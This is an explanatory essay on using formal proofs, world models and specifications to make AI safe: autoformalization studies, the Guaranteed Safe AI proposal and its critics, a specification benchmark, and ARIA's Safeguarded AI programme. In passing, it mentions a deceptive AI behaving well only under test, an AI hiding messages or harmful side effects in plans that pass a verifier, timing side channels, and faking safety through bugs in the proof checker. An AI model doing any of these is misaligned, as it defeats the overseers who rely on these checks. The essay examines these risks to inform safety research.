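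When Claude Opus 4.6 looked for the faulty step and repaired it, the share of traffic rules whose formulas matched rose from 44.7 to 85.3 per cent. Redoing every step without looking for the faulty one raised the share to only 64.7 per cent. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with targeted repairs than by starting again, because it nearly always identified the first step as the faulty one. When Claude located the errors and GPT-5.2 did the rest, the share was 90.7 per cent.

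The rules may have improved less than these gains. A company would use the first formula, but Claude traced about three-quarters of the traffic mismatches to the later steps. Repairing those steps makes the formulas match without changing the first one.

One of the researchers compared 25 of Claude's formulas with the original rules, without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that had passed, 13 were fully faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four had only minor faults, such as a wrong limit. Passing is therefore some evidence that a formula is right, but formulas that fail are often right too.

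This check would miss the mistake in the leave policy. The model translates "at least 12 months" as `(> tenureMonths 12)`. Translating that formula into English gives "more than 12 months", and translating the English back into logic gives `(> tenureMonths 12)` again, so the formulas match. Comparing three separate translations of the original would expose the mistake if only one model made it.

### Formulas that are safe in one direction

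*Safe Autoformalization* (2026), by Acar and Goldweber, who also work for AWS, requires less than an exact translation. It calls a formula *sufficient* for a statement if everything that meets the formula also meets the statement, and *necessary* if everything that meets the statement also meets the formula. An exact translation is both sufficient and necessary.

For the requirement "at least 12 months", the formula "more than 12 months" is sufficient, because everyone who meets it has worked long enough. A program that uses this formula will deny leave to employees with exactly 12 months, who do qualify, but it will never grant leave to someone who doesn't. A sufficient formula is therefore safe to enforce, even if it is too strict.

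The formula "at least 6 months" is necessary, because everyone who qualifies meets it. It would be a bad test for granting leave, but a manager can safely assume that every full-time employee on parental leave has worked there for at least 6 months. Assuming more than 12 months would be a mistake, since some will have exactly 12.

To prove that an employee is eligible, a chatbot needs a sufficient condition that the employee meets, and to prove that an employee is not eligible, it needs a necessary condition that the employee fails. The mistranslated policy used "more than 12 months" as both, so it could prove a false "no". If it had used "more than 12 months" only as a sufficient condition and "at least 6 months" as the necessary one, both kinds of answer would be safe. Full-time employees with 6 to 12 months would get no definite answer, and the company could refer them to a person.

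Acar and Goldweber find such formulas by having a model write ten candidate translations, which a solver orders from strongest to weakest. To find a sufficient formula, a program starts with the strongest and moves to a weaker one only if a language model judges that the extra cases it admits also satisfy the original statement. For example, the only extra case between "more than 12" and "at least 12" is exactly 12 months, so the model only has to judge whether someone with exactly 12 months has "at least 12 months", instead of judging a whole formula. If it wrongly answers no, the program keeps a formula that is too strict but safe. Acar and Goldweber proved in Lean that the method returns sufficient formulas if every yes is right.

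The researchers tested the new technique on safety rules for cloud systems. One rule requires logging for all methods in an "API stage". A stage is a published version of a program's interface, and its methods are the types of request it accepts. Four of the ten candidate readings required logging only for any methods that exist, so a stage with no methods would pass. Three others also required at least one method. AWS treats a stage with no logging as a violation, so the most common reading was unsafe. The new technique selected the stricter one.

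All ten candidates were equivalent for 44 of 64 rules. An expert judged the formulas chosen for the other 20:

| Method of choosing | Matches the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | No formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered candidates, narrow questions | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest group of equivalent candidates | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| A model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
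| Same model, one question about each whole candidate | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The bottom row used the same language model as the top one, so the improvement came from asking narrower questions.

The results were less clear in a larger test with 152 statements. Acar and Goldweber found three unsafe choices and report that the method was safe for at least 98 per cent of the statements. But for ten more statements, no candidate formula was sufficient. The researchers counted these as abstentions, although the program had not recognized the problem and returned a formula anyway. If these ten count as failures, at least 13 of the 152 choices, or 8.6 per cent, were unsafe. The true number could be higher, because people inspected only the cases flagged by the same model that had written the candidates and answered the questions.

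One of the paper's own examples appears to contain a wrong yes. A payment service must use two independent layers of authentication, and the candidates combine security certificates with either a signed token or a list of approved network addresses. According to the paper, customers can rely on the service using certificates. But a token and an address list would also be two layers, so the service doesn't need certificates to meet the requirement.

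When all ten candidates are equivalent, there are no extra cases to ask about. The program also assumes, without checking, that the strongest candidate is sufficient, so in this case it returns the formula without comparing it with the English sentence. If all ten candidates share a misreading, no one will notice unless they read the formula.

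## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Acar and Goldweber found that, for cloud systems, a formula stricter than the original rule can still be safe to enforce. Some researchers want to apply the same principle on a much larger scale, to limit what a powerful AI system can do to the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that above some level of risk, developers should have to provide a quantitative guarantee about a system's effects. The guarantee could be a proof that the system never causes a certain kind of harm, or an upper limit on the chance that it will. The paper's 17 authors include the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

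Dalrymple and colleagues don't think testing can guarantee that an AI system is safe. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. A deceptive system could also behave well only when it recognizes a test. They compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

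### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The guarantee depends on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the outputs meet the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

Suppose an AI system runs a pump that fills a water tank. According to the world model, the water rises by 1 to 3 centimetres a minute while the pump is on. The specification requires the level to stay at or below 200 centimetres. The level is now 130 centimetres, and the AI proposes running the pump for 20 minutes. The water can reach at most 130 + 20 × 3 = 190 centimetres, so the verifier approves the plan. If the AI proposes 25 minutes, the water could reach 205 centimetres, so the verifier rejects the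 plan, even though the most likely level is only about 180.

As in Necula's system, the verifier checks only what it receives. It doesn't need to examine the AI itself, which can be a neural network that nobody understands.

The range of 1 to 3 centimetres is a sound overapproximation, a description that covers everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. A world model can treat people the same way. If someone might open a tap, the model can include both possibilities without predicting which will happen, and the verifier must show the level stays safe in either case. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this approach because they doubt anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and readable.

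They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalize | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
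| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has covered. At level 9, it proves an upper limit on the chance of failure. A formal proof doesn't have to reach level 10, because people can read the program that checks it instead. One system can combine different levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a rougher one of its users.

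The proposal is less absolute than its name suggests, because a "guaranteed safe" system could still have a 1 per cent chance of failure. That figure would also depend on a model of the world that experts had judged good enough.

### Letting AI write the proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro had already made a more ambitious version of the argument in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They want powerful AI to write code together with a proof that the code is safe, while people keep control of the proof checker. This takes four steps: discovering the necessary algorithms and knowledge, writing a specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. People would control the specification, with help from AI. At the time, Tegmark and Omohundro considered the last two steps the really hard ones.

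"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI," a 2023 paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, predicts that the most powerful provably safe AI systems will be ordinary programs instead of neural networks. A neural network would learn how to do a task, and AI tools would then extract what it had learned and rewrite it as code that a prover can handle. The paper also proposes hardware that enforces safety rules. For example, a chip would refuse to run a program without a valid proof, and a DNA synthesizer would refuse an order without one. Such hardware would restrict people who misuse AI as well as the AI itself.

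Tegmark and Omohundro call this approach the only guaranteed way to control AI that is smarter than people. Their argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his theorem about consistency. The completeness theorem implies that if a statement holds in every situation that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate that property, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find it.

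This is a good reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that a system with a proof is safe. The theorem applies to the computer as the axioms describe it, and an attacker can do something the axioms leave out, such as disturbing the memory chips. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware.

### Proofs about models and facts about machines

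The philosopher James Fetzer made a general version of this objection in 1988, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He distinguished a program as an abstract object from the same program running on a physical machine. Logic can establish what the abstract program does, but what the machine does also depends on factors such as its circuits and power supply, and only observation can provide evidence about those.

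*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) applies the same point to AI. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers formally verified that its onboard software would not fail because of bugs. The proofs did not cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

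Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's authors, accepts that the guarantees apply to a model of the world. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that this model can be reliable without being exact. The prediction "The water rises by 1 to 3 centimetres a minute" is vague, but if it is true, it is precise enough for preventing the tank from overflowing.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to allow for an unreliable model. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. Suppose ε is 1 in 1,000 for each minute of pumping. The guaranteed probability of safety is then about 98 per cent for 20 minutes, but only about 24 per cent for a full day. The formula also requires a value for ε, which cannot be obtained by proof.

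To deal with such errors, Ammann proposes monitoring the system while it runs. If the water rises by 4 centimetres in a minute, the model is wrong, and a simple backup controller can turn off the pump. In one such design, the AI stays in control only while the backup could still return the system to safety, so the verifier has to check only a few steps ahead.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, approves of monitoring but argues in a comment on Ammann's reply that a real guarantee would make it pointless. This goes too far, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor tests. But safety then also depends on noticing an error while a backup can still help, which is possible when a tank is filling slowly but not after a virus has escaped from a laboratory.

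Dickson also points out that, even with a perfect model, a buyer may receive a valid proof about a DNA synthesizer and still not know whether it holds for the machine on the bench, which could have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie each proof to a particular system, but acknowledges that people would also need to know that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

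### How much of the world a model must contain

The pump requires a model of only one tank, but Dickson doubts that anyone can build adequate models for the most serious dangers, such as an AI-designed virus. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell with 2 billion atoms. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and the harm from a virus can take years to appear. The data needed to start such a simulation would also be hard to get. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to store a map of about one-millionth of a human brain.

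Ammann replies that safety doesn't require predicting the course of an illness. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. Because this test overapproximates the risk, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann concedes that the full plan is beyond current capabilities.

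Even if the test worked, it would not prove that the DNA is harmless. DNA can also do harm by encoding a poison or a crop disease, and Dickson mentions that it could be inserted directly into human cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds describes modelling biology in the necessary detail as wildly beyond the state of the art.

In another comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro suggests avoiding the biology altogether by having a safety board approve a list of harmless sequences and allowing the synthesizer to make only those. The proof would then only have to show that the machine checks each order against the list and that nobody can bypass the check. This is much more practical, but the board now judges what is harmless, and the proof doesn't make that judgement any more reliable.

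Dalrymple and colleagues offer two more general replies. The first is that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and with a world model they are at least written down where people can criticize them. The second is that if AI can carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, accurate world models must be possible. This second argument has a gap, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a safety model has to cover every plan the verifier might approve. The attacker's model also doesn't need to be human-readable.

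### Defining harm

A world model can predict an effect without determining whether it is harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. It is easier to specify something measurable that usually goes with harm, but a capable system looking for the best way to meet that specification can find one that still causes harm. The rule about the tank, for instance, permits a pumping schedule that drains the town's reservoir.

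The same difficulty arises in software, where every part of the system has exact rules. A commenter on Dickson's essay points out that engineers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But the program might send ordinary requests to someone else's database and trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the specification would need to describe every other system the program might affect. Proving that a program is secure against attack is therefore much easier than proving that it can't damage anything else.

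Defenders of the proposal respond by narrowing its goals. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a particular place or for a limited time. Ammann would specify which situations a system must avoid, without formalizing everything people value. Ammann considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots but promising for power grids, supply chains and similar systems that science already understands well.

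A powerful AI could also hide a message or a harmful side effect inside a plan that meets the specification. Ammann proposes asking for a proof that the plan is the *only* one that meets it. The AI could then only give that plan or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. As another commenter notes, the AI might still send information through how long it takes to answer. Many practical tasks have more than one good solution, so the specification would have to be strict enough to single one out.

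Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters cite simple, well-understood systems to argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that they are necessary. Ammann's list of suitable uses largely confirms this. Ammann answers that narrow guarantees still reduce the danger, because a hostile AI or a criminal can do less damage if power grids and water supplies are secure. That is a good reason to verify infrastructure, but verified infrastructure doesn't guarantee anything about the AI itself.

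### Who checks the specification

The more a specification covers, the harder it is for people to review. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on thousands of lines of definitions, and a comprehensive definition of harm would probably need many more. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that people audit small parts of a specification, with AI helping by criticizing a draft or finding cases where two versions differ. Auditing the parts can still miss an error in how they fit together, or something that every part leaves out.

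Software is the closest available test of how well AI can write specifications. Here the world model is only the rules of a programming language and a description of the permitted inputs, and harm is only a wrong output. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) contains 581 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. AI agents had to write a specification for each problem in Verus, a system that verifies Rust programs using the solver Z3.

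A specification in Verus has two parts. The precondition defines which inputs are valid, and the postcondition defines which outputs are correct. One simple example is a program that searches a sorted list for a number and returns the first position where it occurs, or −1 if it is absent. Agarwal and colleagues show four ways to get the specification wrong:

| Mistake | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The precondition requires every number to be larger than the one before | A verified program may fail on lists with repeated numbers |
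| The precondition doesn't require a sorted list | A correct program that relies on sorting can't pass |
| The postcondition doesn't allow −1 | A correct program can't pass |
| The postcondition accepts any position where the number occurs | A program that returns the third copy can pass |

The mistakes in the top and bottom rows are the dangerous ones, because the proof succeeds and the program is still wrong.

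Specifications are normally meant for a prover and can't be run like a program. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus so that they could run each specification on examples with known answers. The examples included "hacks", unusual inputs that contestants designed to break each other's programs. A specification passed only if it accepted every valid example and rejected every invalid one.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 77.8 per cent of the problems. Other leading models passed 51.1 to 57.8 per cent, and open models passed 21.5 to 25.5 per cent. The agents often wrote unfaithful specifications even for problems they could solve with correct code. A model acting as judge missed 26 per cent of the failures that the tests caught.

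These results date from May 2026, and newer models would probably do better. But measured success fell steadily as Agarwal and colleagues added more examples, so some specifications that passed probably still contain errors. The test also used contest problems, which state exactly what they require and come with many examples that people have already checked. The first specification for a new kind of AI system would have neither advantage.

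### ARIA's change of plan

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", programs that check each output before it can affect the world.

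The plan has since changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI because general models were improving so quickly that they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for this work to its tools for building models, specifications and proofs.

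ARIA then cancelled the second round of funding for physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, attributes this change to rapid progress in AI, which had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't restrict a model that anyone can run without the gatekeeper. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser.

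The programme is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with aims that range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. There is a good precedent in an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, where formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. But verifying the software took so much labour that few others could do the same.

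Some work on physical systems continues. A team studying medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described. None of ARIA's accounts describes a finished system that puts a powerful general AI behind a world model, a specification and a verifier. In early 2025, Hatfield-Dodds called the whole proposal "vaporware", and another commenter thought this unfair because the main paper was less than a year old. That defence is weaker now, although the programme still has a year to run.

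Hatfield-Dodds also welcomes better software security but doesn't consider it an AI safety plan in itself. Others reply that it can at least keep people from stealing dangerous models. Both views are compatible with ARIA's new plan, which is more modest than the original. It uses AI to strengthen the systems that a dangerous AI might attack, and no longer depends on governments forcing every such AI through a gatekeeper.

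### What cheaper proofs change

In 2024, Dickson expected AI to help much more with proofs than with models and specifications. Proofs have since become far easier to produce. In *Provably Safe AI* (2025), Tegmark reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. In 2026, AI wrote tens of millions of lines of Lean proofs within weeks. AI has made the most progress on the two steps that Tegmark and Omohundro had called really hard.

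The verifier has therefore become much easier to build wherever a good model and specification already exist, as they do for many programs and chip designs. Software needs a new proof each time engineers change the code, so keeping it verified is practical only when proofs are easy to produce. People can also test a specification more easily, by proving consequences it should have or finding a counterexample.

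A flaw in the proof checker can let an AI fake safety by proving a false theorem, as the bugs in Lean's kernel show, though Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that even the most powerful AI can't do this. But the checker they had in mind was only 300 lines long, and con-leche comes with its own proof, so this part of the problem seems solvable.

Making proofs easier to produce helps much less with the world model. AI can draft one, but someone still has to measure the pump, find out whether the tank has a second inlet and confirm that the installed machine matches the design. Choosing an acceptable level of risk is also as hard as before, since it depends on what people are willing to accept. Ammann writes that as proofs multiply, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to audit carefully. Part of ARIA's programme is developing tools to help with this,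 for instance by pointing out hidden assumptions. But Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

With today's provers, an engineer could easily get proofs for a million pumping schedules. If the tank has a second inlet that nobody put in the model, it could still overflow even if every proof is valid.
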